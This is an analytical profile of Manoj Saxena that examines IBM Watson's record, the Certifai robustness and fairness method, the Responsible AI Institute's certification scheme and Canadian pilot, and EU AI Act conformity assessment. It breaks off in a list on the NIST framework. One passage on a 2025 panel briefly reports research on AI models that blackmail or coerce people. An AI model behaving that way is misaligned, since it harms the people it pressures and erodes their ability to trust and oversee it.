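# Manoj Saxena on responsible AI certification and trustworthy AI governance

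## From IBM Watson to a nonprofit for AI oversight, 2011 to 2020

Manoj Saxena is a technology entrepreneur and investor. In 2011 he became the first general manager of the business that IBM set up around Watson, its quiz-winning computer system. He later founded a nonprofit, AI Global (today the Responsible AI Institute), and an AI safety company, Trustwise. He advocates "responsible AI", which means designing, building and using AI so that it is safe, fair, explainable and accountable to the people it affects. His approach borrows its vocabulary from product safety, along with the old idea that someone other than the seller should check the product.

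### What certification means

A standard for electric kettles might require that a kettle switch off when the water boils and that its handle stay cool enough to hold. *Conformity assessment* is checking a kettle against those requirements, whether the checking is done by the manufacturer, a supermarket chain that wants to stock it, or an outside laboratory. *Self-attestation* is when the manufacturer tests its own kettle and prints "meets the standard" on the box, with no outside check. *Certification* is a written statement from an independent body that the kettle passes. Because that body may be careless or swayed by the fees it earns, *accreditation* adds a check on the certifier. A recognised body, usually a national one such as the Standards Council of Canada, confirms that the certifier is competent and impartial, without needing to test kettles itself. The *scheme owner* writes the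 rules and keeps them up to date, and may leave the testing to others.

A model that decides on loans is harder to test than a kettle. A kettle that passes in March will probably boil water the same way in June, and a thermometer can settle disputes about how hot its handle gets. After a loan model's test, the mix of applicants may change, or its developer may retrain it. People also disagree about what a fair decision is.

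### Selling Watson, 2011 to 2014

David Ferrucci, an AI researcher at IBM, led the project that built Watson, so the phrase "father of IBM Watson" that often follows Saxena's name is misleading. Ferrucci (2013) describes almost four years of intensive work by his team before Watson beat two human champions at *Jeopardy!* in January 2011. Before Saxena's appointment, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) were already considering business uses for the technology in health care, compliance and customer support in *Building Watson*.

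Saxena's job was to turn Watson, which had won a game show, into a product companies would pay for. He had founded and sold two software companies, Webify and Exterprise, before he joined IBM. A biography in Insight Partners' *The Future of AI is Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2017) lists him as general manager of Watson "from 2006 to 2014", but the same article gives 2011 as the year he took over, so the longer span is presumably his whole time at IBM.

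Saxena was selling Watson, software that took a question in ordinary English, drew on hundreds of sources, collected hundreds of possible answers, and weighed and combined the evidence for them. IBM (2014) dates Watson for healthcare from August 2011 and Watson for financial services from March 2012. Retail and travel followed. *Saxena Leaves IBM, Watson Not Talking* (Burger, 2014) lists the Cleveland Clinic, MD Anderson Cancer Center, the insurer WellPoint, The North Face, Travelocity and Kayak among the users.

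Saxena made large promises for Watson. In October 2011, when his group had about 100 people, he told SiliconANGLE that Watson was "a reasoning and learning system" and that he wanted to correct the idea that it only answered questions (*IBM Watson Moves Beyond Jeopardy to the Doctor's Office*, 2011). By late 2013, Burger reports, he was telling an IBM conference that everything before Watson would come to look like a giant calculator, and that the new machines would "reason, think, understand and learn". Yet in a September 2011 interview, quoted in *IBM Stays the Course With Watson* (Taft, 2014), he had said that realising Watson's full value would take five, seven or perhaps ten years.

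Watson was slow to bring in revenue. IT Business Edge's *Is IBM Watson Struggling?* (2014) cites a *Wall Street Journal* story, based on an internal transcript, which reported that IBM's chief executive, Virginia Rometty, wanted Watson to bring in $10 billion a year within ten years. Its total revenue as of late October 2013 was under $100 million. In the same story, Saxena says that one of Watson's first big projects, with MD Anderson, was "in a ditch" in early 2013. IBM and the hospital publicly announced the project that October.

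Watson's trouble was largely with reading doctors' notes, which are full of jargon and abbreviations. It could recommend sound cancer treatments when staff fed it tidy, structured data. But according to MIT Technology Review's *Facing Doubters, IBM Expands Plans for Watson* (2014), researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York found that it picked out all the key facts in a patient's records less than half the time. IBM responded by putting $1 billion and some 2,000 staff into a new Watson Group under another executive, Michael Rhodin. Saxena left in February 2014 for The Entrepreneurs' Fund, a venture capital firm, where he planned to back start-ups that built on Watson, as Lev-Ram (2014) reported in *IBM Watson chief departs to join Silicon Valley venture fund*.

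The projects he had started, or that grew out of them, mostly went badly. MD Anderson put its system on hold in late 2016. *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a University of Texas audit that put the cost at more than $62.1 million, excluding the hospital's staff time. The article also notes that pilot tests at other hospitals never took place. IBM called the project a success and said the system's advice matched experts' 90 percent of the time. The auditors looked at procurement and expressly gave no opinion on whether the technology worked.

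IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering and brought it to market. The news outlet STAT investigated the product three years after sales began, and its findings appear in Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. A few dozen hospitals had adopted the system. Its recommendations were based on what a couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors said they would do, and it did not learn from whether patients survived. No independent study had tested it. Existing studies mostly measured how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own doctors, which shows only that a system can copy current practice. The agreement rate was about 33 percent in Denmark and as high as 96 percent for some cancers elsewhere.

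Hospitals were buying Watson's advice on chemotherapy largely on IBM's word. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, told STAT that a clinical trial was unnecessary, since nobody had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is poor because patients without Watson could still get advice from an oncologist, whereas a person falling without a parachute has no such alternative.

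By 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects, according to MM+M, a trade magazine for medical marketing. Ridley wrote in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* that IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell health data and analytics assets from its Watson Health business, but not the core Watson technology, reportedly for more than $1 billion. Saxena had left eight years earlier, and it would be unfair to hold him responsible for the whole record, though the pitch and the first customers were his.

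### "Children playing with bombs"

By 2017 Saxena was executive chairman of CognitiveScale, a company in Austin, Texas, that made AI software for businesses. In a keynote that year, summarised by Insight Partners, he said that 99 percent of AI was not ready for companies to use and that "people confuse press releases with product". He recalled that one of his first acts at Watson had been to stop people calling it "Dr. Watson". He said machines should make suggestions and leave the decisions to humans, like JARVIS, the assistant in the *Iron Man* films, rather than HAL, the computer in *2001* that makes decisions for its crew.

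His working example was an asthma unit at a children's hospital in Dallas. Software he had helped create picked up a pollen warning, matched it against patients' addresses and histories, and proposed steps such as vouchers for transport to the hospital. The nurses chose which steps to take. According to the summary, which gives no figures, the system reduced asthma attacks.

The keynote also contains an early, commercial form of his case for oversight, in which a company must be able to explain an AI system before it can sell it. If a patient dies on a treatment plan that an AI system proposed, nobody can put the computer on the witness stand to explain why it preferred that plan, so the company's lawyers will never let it release the product.

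In *Artificial Intelligence Will Dramatically Affect Businesses* (2018), a conversation with the Dallas Fed late that year, he listed four lessons from Watson: computing had entered a new age, people should work with machines and not against them, AI succeeds when firms apply it deep within one industry, and systems that learn differ from systems that follow fixed rules. The list leaves out independent testing, which is a little surprising given how Watson's hospital projects had gone. He did ask for rules that would treat the ownership and use of data as a basic human right, and for access to AI across classes and regions. He worried most about AI as a weapon. He was less consistent on jobs, saying that AI "will replace tasks, not jobs" but then naming credit authorisers, brokerage clerks and baseball umpires among the jobs it would displace and in many cases replace.

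"Right now, we are like children playing with bombs," Saxena told Business Insider, comparing AI to nuclear power in war. He was worried not about killer robots but about "invisible algorithms" that would decide who gets into which college, who gets a loan or a visa, who is promoted and what healthcare people receive. He expected people with the know-how and computing power to grow richer, and the grievances behind Brexit and its American counterparts to grow too. Without proper regulation, he warned, civil unrest could follow, and he already saw signs of it in the public anger at Silicon Valley.

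Saxena called himself an "AI pragmatist", somewhere between Mark Zuckerberg's optimism and Elon Musk's alarm, with hopes for AI as great as his fears. He thought AI could widen access to education and make better use of resources. In Xconomy's *Five Questions For … Manoj Saxena, AI Investor & Ex-IBM Watson Chief*, he said it could also help with climate change and equal economic opportunity. He also expected humans to merge with their machines into a new species, "homo digitalis".

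### Certifai and the smallest change

In 2019 CognitiveScale launched Cortex Certifai, a product for inspecting the models that companies often use to make loan and insurance decisions from rows and columns of data. It gave each model a single risk score, which the company likened to FICO, the credit score that American lenders use. Saxena explained in AIwire's *Attacking the AI Trust Gap* (2019) that customers did not need to reveal how a model worked, only to supply its input data and outcomes. Certifai then ran slightly altered versions of the data through the model, hundreds of thousands of times or more, to find where its decisions changed. A run took from six hours to several tens of hours. Jackson National, a life insurer, was an early customer.

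Henderson, Sharma and colleagues describe the workflow in *Certifai*. A developer gives the toolkit a table of cases and a connection for querying the model. For each case, the toolkit looks for a *counterfactual explanation*, the most similar made-up case that gets a different answer. An example is "Had your income been $5,000 higher, you would have got the loan."

The method comes from a paper by two CognitiveScale scientists and a student at the University of Texas. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, write the search as

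$$\min_{c} \; d(x,c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c) \neq f(x)$$

where *x* is the real case, *c* the made-up one, *f* the model's decision and *d* the distance between the two cases. The algorithm never looks inside *f*. It starts from random cases on the other side of the decision and keeps those closest to *x*. It then alters some of their values at random, swaps values between them, throws out any that no longer flip the decision, and repeats. The user can fix some features or limit their range, and needs to. Without limits, the search told one person at risk of diabetes to cut their body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which no one could do and live.

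The average distance across all cases measures robustness, because a model is harder to fool when a typical case must change more before the decision flips. The average within one group measures what the paper calls *burden*, or how much that group's members must change to get a good outcome.

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with an income of $50,000 or more and looks at nothing else.

| Applicant | Group | Income | Decision | Smallest change that flips it |
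|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $45,000 | Refused | Rise of $5,000 |
| 2 | A | $40,000 | Refused | Rise of $10,000 |
| 3 | B | $35,000 | Refused | Rise of $15,000 |
| 4 | B | $30,000 | Refused | Rise of $20,000 |
| 5 | A | $60,000 | Approved | Fall of just over $10,000 |
| 6 | B | $65,000 | Approved | Fall of just over $15,000 |

The average over all six is about $12,500, and that is the model's robustness. Among the refused applicants, group A's burden is $7,500 and group B's is $17,500. (Real models use many features, so the method first puts them on a common scale.)

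The paper's tests are modest but encouraging. The robustness score ranked three well-known image-recognition networks in the same order as an established measure that needs access to a model's internals, although the error margins of the lower two overlapped. On census data, with a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, the burden was higher for Black people and those recorded as "Other" than for the remaining groups. Sharma and colleagues treat such a gap only as a sign of possible unfairness, which is right. The lender in the table applies one rule to everybody without seeing their group. Group B's burden is higher because its refused applicants earn less, and measuring distance can't show whether income is a fair test for a loan.

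Burden can also make the wrong group look worse off. If a hundred more people from group B applied, each earning $49,000, and the model refused them all, group B's burden would drop from $17,500 to about $1,300, far below group A's. This happens because burden is an average over refused applicants and doesn't reflect how many there are. Robustness has a similar flaw, since nobody can flip the decisions of a model that refuses everyone.

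The method also doesn't identify causes. It describes the model's behaviour, so a borrower can't learn from it whether a higher income would make repayment more likely. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) faults CERTIFAI for pursuing closeness alone and ignoring qualities such as how few features an explanation changes. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), cites work by Artelt and Hammer in which counterfactual advice was more fragile for minority groups, so that a small error in someone's record could make the advice useless.

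Certifai uses these distances and the made-up cases to compute scores for robustness, fairness and explainability (an explanation that changes fewer features counts as easier to understand). It adds a performance score, such as accuracy, and combines all four into the AI Trust Index. CognitiveScale's *AI Trust Index* documentation says that the four count equally by default and that the user may set any weight to zero. A model with 90 out of 100 on three qualities and 40 on fairness therefore gets 77.5 by default, but 90 if the user sets the fairness weight to zero. In its launch release, CognitiveScale had promised five dimensions, including data rights and compliance, but neither of these is among the four scores in the average.

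The comparison with FICO fails here. A credit score is useful to a bank because the borrower doesn't calculate it. Henderson and colleagues name the model's own developer as Certifai's intended user, and the developer also picks the data and the weights. That is a sensible way to choose between two models before release, but as evidence for outsiders it is self-attestation, even though the product's name suggests certification.

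### AI Global

Certification based on such a score would require an independent body, and Saxena already chaired a candidate for that role, AI Global. The organization said it was founded in 2017 by the University of Texas, the insurer USAA and CognitiveScale (AI Global, 2019).

Other accounts date the institute's founding differently. The Responsible AI Institute's 2022 announcement, *RAI Institute Launches First-of-Its-Kind AI Certification Pilot*, places it three years earlier, in 2019. Saxena's 2025 post on the institute's site says he founded it eight years earlier, which points to 2017. The institute's self-description, reproduced on Populer's *Responsible AI Institute* page, says it has been at work since 2016, and AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gives the same year. Cause IQ's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute* entry, which draws on American tax filings, dates the legal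 entity's formation to 2019. Most likely an informal group came first and the registered charity later, though that would not explain the 2016 date.

AI Global's stated purpose was to turn research into practical tools for responsible AI. In 2019 it listed three tools. The Responsible AI Portal was a library of standards, policies, models and data. The Responsible AI Designer was an online questionnaire to help teams spot problems in their own systems. The Responsible AI Check was to be an independent certification mark that consumers could recognise, based on an AI Trust Index.

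According to CognitiveScale's launch release, AI Global had developed that index with the company and others. CognitiveScale had also co-founded the nonprofit, shared a chairman with it and sold the software that measured systems against the index. An accreditor would have questioned these overlapping roles. AI Global hired Ashley Casovan to run the organisation in August 2019. She came from the Canadian government, where she had led work on what AI Global called the first national government AI policy.

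## The case for certification and how the scheme worked, 2020 to 2023

Under Casovan, AI Global set out to turn its planned mark into a scheme that outside auditors could apply. Saxena chaired the organisation and publicly endorsed the plan, but Casovan and her staff made the detailed argument for it.

### The argument for a mark

Casovan gave the argument in its simplest form in a set of slides, the Responsible AI Institute's *Adopting Responsible AI in Practice* (2021):

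1. Advice on responsible AI is plentiful but hard to apply. AI Global alone had mapped more than 90 standards, policies, white papers and frameworks.
2. Many companies claim that their systems are ethical, and consumers still don't trust AI.
3. In other industries, accredited certification has helped consumers know what to trust.
4. An independent mark could therefore do the same for AI systems.

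A year later, in the Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Program White Paper* (2022), her team promised that certification would make it easier for companies to comply with present and future rules, reduce purchasing officers' risk, and give consumers "comfort that rights, privacy, and civil liberties are protected".

The first two premises are sound. Hospitals that bought Watson's cancer advice on IBM's word had no good way to check it. Honest vendors, in turn, have no good way to show buyers that their products are sound. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, the institute's director of partnerships, told the Cybersecurity Law Report in 2023 that suppliers spend "a ton of time" explaining their AI products to buyers. A certification mark would let them show that a system was sound without sharing lots of private information.

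The argument is weaker when it moves from other industries to AI, because it assumes that people agree on what to test and that the test can tell good systems from bad. Distrust is also sometimes justified, so a mark that makes people trust every system a little more, deserving or not, leaves buyers worse off. Casovan's slides contain no evidence on this point, and she could hardly have had any, because no scheme was running yet.

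Her slides include a survey of interest with 80 responses. Twenty-two organisations wanted their products certified, and 24 wanted to become certification partners.

### From working group to beta

In December 2020 AI Global set up a working group with the World Economic Forum and the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a centre for research on technology and society at the University of Toronto. The institute's director, Gillian Hadfield, said the group aimed for "the first comprehensive, third-party accredited certification for AI systems", according to AI Global's *Independent Certification Working Group Launched for Advancing Ethical and Responsible AI*.

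AI Global released a beta version of the certification in 2021 and renamed itself the Responsible AI Institute at the same time. It said more than 200 experts had helped build the beta, working from the OECD's five principles on AI. American Express, the health insurer Anthem, Deloitte, Ernst & Young and CognitiveScale were among the organisations that helped design and pilot it. Saxena called the launch and the new name "a major milestone". The institute planned to make the certification generally available later that year.

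### Eighty-nine questions

By June 2022 the Responsible AI Institute had written a full certification scheme and tried it out on three organisations that asked to stay anonymous. Its *Responsible AI Certification Program Guidebook* (2022) describes the rules. The scheme certifies one AI system in one use, never a whole company. To develop its scoring, the institute studied programmes such as Fairtrade, the Marine Stewardship Council and LEED, which rates buildings on their environmental performance.

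An auditor asks 89 questions in six areas, which the institute calls dimensions. The examples below come from a draft version for hiring software, in the Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Program Scheme Document (Sample)* (2022).

| Dimension | What it covers | Sample question | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| System operations | Purpose, data, human oversight | How much human support does the system have? | 5 for full support throughout, 0 for none |
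| Explainability and interpretability | Whether people learn that AI was involved, why it decided as it did, and how to appeal | Can people learn the reasons for an outcome? | 3 for yes, 0 for no |
| Accountability | Who oversees the system and reviews its failures | Has the team reviewed the risks and acted on them? | 5 for yes, 0 for no |
| Consumer protection | Privacy and possible harm | Do people learn how the company uses their data? | 3 for yes, 0 for no |
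| Bias and fairness | Efforts to find and reduce bias | Does anyone on the team know employment discrimination law or policy? | 3 for yes, 0 for no |
| Robustness | Unusual cases, attacks, changing data | What safeguards exist for extreme cases? | 3 for each safeguard listed, 0 for none |

Each answer earns 0 ("needs improvement"), 1 ("satisfactory"), 3 ("good") or 5 ("excellent"), though some questions stop at 3. A company can also write its own answer, which the auditor scores by judgement. If *e* is the number of points a system earns in a dimension and *a* the number available, the system must meet the first condition below before the second number counts:

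$$\frac{e_k}{a_k} \ge 0.5 \;\text{ in every dimension } k, \qquad \text{total score} = \frac{\sum_k e_k}{\sum_k a_k}$$

A total of at least 50 percent earns the level "Certified". Silver starts at 60 percent, Gold at 70 and Platinum at 80. Bonus questions can raise a system's score only if it has already passed.

Suppose that each dimension has four questions worth five points, so 20 points per dimension and 120 in all.

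| System | Points in the six dimensions | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18, 18, 18, 18, 18, 9 | 99 (82.5%) | Not certified |
| B | 18, 18, 18, 18, 18, 10 | 100 (83.3%) | Platinum |
| C | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 60 (50%) | Certified |

System A has a Platinum total, but it fails because 9 out of 20 is only 45 percent. That is the purpose of the floor: a company can't make up for a badly biased system with excellent documentation elsewhere. The floor also makes a cliff. One more point, from a single answer that moves from "needs improvement" to "satisfactory", turns A into B and takes it from no certificate to the highest level. System C could earn its certificate with full marks on half the questions and zero on the rest. (The labels don't help. A system rated "satisfactory" on every five-point question would score 20 percent and fail.)

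### A lender goes through the scheme

If a bank wants a certificate for software that decides on loans, the institute begins with *calibration*, which means fitting the general questions to that use. It maps the harms the software could cause, consults people who know lending, and adds, drops or rescores questions. While working with one financial institution, it found that an opaque lending system could make it harder for customers to spot mistakes in the size or price of a loan.

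The bank then hires an auditor trained and accredited by the institute. The institute's accreditation is weaker than a national body's. The institute was then seeking approval for its scheme from the Standards Council of Canada, and American and British bodies were to join a later review.

The auditor first checks that the bank has all the required documents, and stops if it doesn't. A few filtering questions determine which of the other questions apply. The bank must support every scored answer with documents. The Responsible AI Institute expected an audit to take up to 90 days after the documents were submitted. The bank receives a report with scores and advice for each dimension and, if it passes, a logo. It must say on its website which system the logo covers and that its other systems are not certified.

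The bank must renew the certificate every year, generally with the same audit firm, and the new score replaces the old one. A failed renewal suspends the certificate for at least six months. A government regulator's finding that clearly links the system to illegal or harmful activity also does this, though in that case the bank can end the suspension by passing a new assessment. The bank can't change auditors during a suspension, which stops it from looking for a more lenient one.

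If the bank disputes a score, it complains to the auditing firm that gave the score. The firm has 120 days to decide, and if it misses the deadline the bank wins automatically. This is a poor rule, since a firm that wants to keep a client happy can give it a better score by doing nothing for four months. Unresolved cases go to the institute for a final decision. A customer who was wrongly refused a loan has no right to dispute the certificate.

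### The Canadian pilot

The Responsible AI Institute and the Standards Council of Canada announced a pilot on 26 May 2022 in the institute's *RAI Institute and Standards Council of Canada Launch First AI Certification Pilot* (2022). The title described it as a certification pilot, but its stated aim was to work out how to assess AI *management systems*, the policies and controls an organisation uses to run its AI. The pilot would use a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which covers an organisation's processes and not any single AI system.

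The council announced that EY had joined as the assessor in a release reproduced in the Responsible AI Institute's *SCC Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Management Systems*. In spring 2023 the Cybersecurity Law Report wrote that, for the institute's part of the pilot, EY would use the institute's questions to assess automated lending at ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta. The council seemed ready to approve the scheme for lending systems by that summer, after which EY and other accredited assessors could license it.

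The Responsible AI Institute gives a different account in its later *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*. In it, the system is "Next Best Conversation", a tool that suggests to ATB's staff what to discuss with a customer. The institute's own team calibrated the questions, reviewed the documents and scored the answers. Fairly AI, which sells compliance software, helped test some controls. The tool received a provisional certificate, and the institute said its next step was to test the scheme further.

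The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) describes two separate assessments in the pilot. EY assessed ATB as an organisation against the draft standard, while the institute assessed the tool against its own scheme. The institute had no formal auditor, and the council advised using trained assessors next time. The council doesn't mention any certificate, and in September 2024 it still described the institute's scheme as a draft.

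The pilot did not test independent certification of an AI system, because the institute both wrote the questions and marked the answers, and ATB was a member that had developed its responsible AI work with the institute's support. The council notes that the institute couldn't coach ATB during the pilot. EY wasn't fully independent of the institute either, since Cathy Cobey, one of EY's two main contributors to the pilot, had joined the institute's advisory board by 2021.

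ATB chose the recommender because it affects customers directly and carries ethical and reputational risks, but it was scored as a "low-risk, low agency AI system", with the required scores adjusted to match. A bad suggestion to a bank employee does less damage than a wrongly refused loan, so the change of system makes the result weak evidence of how the scheme would handle lending.

The pilot was more useful as a trial of the certification process. The institute replaced or removed about five of its roughly 100 questions. EY and ATB found that their hardest task was listing all the AI in the bank, because models turn up in vendors' products, open-source software and departments not usually thought of as technical.

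The council also ran a simple experiment in which ATB completed the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment before and after its work on the draft standard. The assessment is a questionnaire that scores a system's risks and the steps taken against them. ATB's score for reducing risk went up. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one bank with no comparison group, and EY helped ATB towards compliance, which a certifier would not normally do. The higher score also doesn't show that customers fared better.

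By April 2024 the working group set up in 2020 had produced recommendations, published in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024). Its members described AI certification as "almost ready but not running yet". The first problem they raised was that nobody had settled what certification should achieve or who should decide. They also said demand was weak, and that nobody will pay to develop standards and train auditors without a reasonable hope of customers. They wanted governments to require certification for high-risk uses and to favour certified systems when buying AI. Some members had an interest in this advice, including people from EY and from Armilla, whose AI warranties the group recommended as a complement to certification.

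### Would a good score mean a good system?

The most serious objection is that the scheme mostly gives points for paperwork. In the sample questions, the Responsible AI Institute accepts a team member's profile as evidence of expertise in discrimination, and a short description by the company as evidence that applicants can learn why they were rejected. Under robustness, a company earns three points for having an outsider attack the system to find its weaknesses, and also three for stating that "preventive and precautionary measures have been taken". A hiring tool could collect all of these points and still rank women below equally qualified men. Somebody would have to run the tool on test applicants to find that out, much as Certifai did with altered data. The full scheme does ask about bias testing, and Fairly AI did some testing in the pilot, but a company can earn points for having tested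 without the auditor repeating the test.

The defence of paperwork is that a test can show that a system works today, but not whether anyone would notice if it stopped working next month. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue that an outside reviewer should therefore examine both the process behind a system and its outcomes. Their method, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, combines interviews with everyone from leaders to affected communities, a rubric of good practice for each stage of a system's life, and checks of data, models and experimental results. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system.

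This support is modest because the researchers ran both trials themselves. The institute's scoring also depends heavily on a good process leading to good outcomes. The researchers don't claim to have shown that it does, which would take long studies across many fields.

Under the 2022 scheme, a system can score zero on a vital question and still reach the pass mark by making up the points elsewhere in the same dimension. A kettle that fails to switch off would not be certified because its handle stays cool. In the institute's favour, the floor limits such trades, the levels let buyers distinguish a bare pass from a Platinum, and a low first step may bring in companies that would otherwise do nothing. These are fair points for matters of degree, such as how thoroughly a team documents its work, but they are less convincing for a customer's right to appeal. A short list of questions that every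 system must pass would solve most of the problem.

The scoring also involves value judgements. A company earns five points if its own team provides the system and can modify it, but three if a third party does both. The Responsible AI Institute reasons that an in-house team is quicker to fix faults and easier to hold to account, though a small bank might well be safer with a specialist's product. The institute said in its white paper that its programme "takes the guesswork out of what it means to be responsible". The working group, which included Casovan, was more cautious, holding that standards are not an effective place to decide what society wants from AI and that governments have to set those goals first.

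As with financial accounts, the company under review chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor known for failing clients may lose business. The usual remedy for this old problem is accreditation. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, a certifier, makes this case in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025), where he warns against cheap certificates from firms that no accreditor has examined. He has an interest, since MHM had just become the first firm that the Standards Council of Canada accredited to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. He is still right, and his warning also applies to the institute's provisional certificate.

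Britain has also focused on who checks AI assessors. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents outside assurance as a way to build confidence in AI and speed its adoption. *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, a summary by the blogger wildandempty, lists four obstacles the government sees: uneven quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information and a need for innovation. To raise quality, the government considered professional credentials for assessors, certification of their methods, and accreditation of their firms. It thought a regulated professional body might be premature, according to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, an article from ICAEW, the English accountants' institute. If assessors do not yet have an agreed qualification, a certificate's value depends largely on who signed it.

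Finally, AI systems change between audits. A bank could retrain its lending model the day after certification and keep the logo until the next renewal, since the guidebook doesn't list a change to the system among its grounds for suspension. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute report, ordinary certification suits AI poorly because developers alter software gradually, incoming data shifts, and many companies build on models that someone else trained for another purpose. For the near term, the working group proposed examining how a company manages its AI, assessing the likely effects, and monitoring the system after release. It recommended joint certificates covering both the organisation and the system.

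The Canadian pilot supported the same conclusion. Sartoretto reports that ISO/IEC 42001 is general by design and that in riskier settings it needs a companion scheme with testable criteria, as forestry and food safety already have. The institute had tried to write such a scheme for AI, but most of its published sample questions test what a company can document.

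## What Saxena asks of lawmakers and company leaders, 2021 to 2026

The working group that reported on AI certification in 2024 wanted governments to require it for high-risk uses, but Saxena has asked them for less. He usually uses analogies to talk about regulation, and he has said little about who should enforce the rules, what the penalties should be, or whether any law should require a certificate. His speaker biography, AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Manoj Saxena*, presents the Responsible AI Institute as a source of "practical governance solutions, not just policy advocacy". The title of the institute's *From Policy to Practice*, which announced a change of strategy in 2025, reflects the same preference.

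### From nuclear power to "a target"

In a lecture reported by Wilson (2019) in *Seeking Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Saxena said that AI was too important to leave to technologists. He wanted a public conversation about it "before we have our own version of Hiroshima".

His strongest call for regulation came in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. He told a conference of mortgage bankers that AI "needs regulation the way we regulate nuclear power", according to MBA NewsLink's *Managing AI with the ‘Father of IBM Watson’* (2023). That would be very strict, since a nuclear plant can't start up without a licence and inspectors can order it to close. Saxena did not say which parts of nuclear regulation he wanted for AI, and he spent much of the talk advising companies on how to start using the technology.

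In 2025, when he chaired a panel at the TEDAI conference in San Francisco (transcript in PwC's *How do you govern AI globally?*, 2026), Saxena was more worried about AI than before but asked for less. Research on models that blackmail or coerce people had alarmed him. He compared AI agents to "thousands of Chuckys", the killer doll in the horror films, each with a knife in one hand and a credit card in the other. He wanted the government to set out what good AI looks like ("It doesn't have to regulate, but set a target"), work more closely with industry, as it once had on semiconductors, and change its purchasing so that start-ups could sell to it too.

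These requests fit badly with Saxena's own reading of history. Earlier in the session he had said that the two main drivers of progress were "either enforcements or disasters", and that governments were backing away from enforcement. By that reasoning, a target that nobody enforces leaves disasters as the main driver. Government agencies could partly enforce the target by refusing to buy AI that missed it, but on purchasing Saxena asked only for fairer access for sellers. He also said that companies "need to regulate themselves more".

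His comparison with cars has a similar problem. He said car safety was an afterthought until about 40 years ago and hundreds of thousands of people died, whereas AI may have only three to five years to catch up. But Congress passed the main American car-safety law in 1966, and federal rules required seat belts in new cars from 1968, so car makers had help from the law.

The Responsible AI Institute has leaned further towards binding rules than its chairman. In late 2023 it wrote in an unsigned post, *The Rise of Responsible AI*, that "translating principles into binding rules remains key". Casovan, who had stepped down as executive director but still sat on its board, told Canadian MPs that they needed to "augment or look at existing legislation", according to openparliament.ca.

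### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Saxena's most specific idea about regulation is that the rules should depend on how AI is used. At TEDAI he compared AI to chemicals. Nobody minds the ones in toothpaste, paint must not contain lead, and a nuclear facility needs special handling. He gave the EU AI Act as an example of this approach.

The Act bans some uses and lets companies sell *high-risk* systems only after a conformity assessment. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, and National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these "stand-alone" uses. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that safety law already covers, such as a medical device. Software that judges whether a person should get a loan is therefore high-risk, but the tool in the Canadian pilot, which suggested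 conversation topics to bank staff, probably wouldn't be.

Article 43 of the Act determines who checks the system. The *provider* is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and a *notified body* is an outside assessor that an EU country has approved to check such systems.

| High-risk system | Who checks it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the EU's official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
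| Other stand-alone uses, such as hiring and lending | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The official standards matter for every row. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a system that meets it has a *presumption of conformity*, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

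A lender that builds its own loan model would first confirm that its quality management meets the Act. It would then check the model's technical documentation against the Act's requirements, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy, and confirm that it built and monitors the model as documented. Finally, it would sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the model in an EU database. This is self-attestation, because no outsider has to review the model first, though it is backed by fines. The lender must also repeat the assessment after a substantial change to the model, a safeguard the institute's 2022 scheme lacked.

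Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates shown in the table. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the old deadline. Saxena had said at TEDAI that the EU was "kind of backing off". He was right about the timing, although the same law added two new bans.

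A private certificate such as the institute's has no legal standing in this process. It can't replace the provider's own assessment or a notified body's, and it creates no presumption of conformity. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't be enough to show compliance either, because the Act also sets requirements for each system.

A certificate may still be useful. A lender preparing for an outside audit has to collect much of the documentation that the Act requires, and the auditor may find gaps before a regulator does. The Act does not require an outside check for hiring and lending tools, and Saxena's case for independent certification is strongest there, but it holds only if the auditor tests the system.

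### The NIST framework and the institute's questions

The institute rebuilt its own questions around an American model, the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in January 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** the organisation sets its policies, decides who is responsible for what, and settles how much risk it will accept. This function supports the other three.
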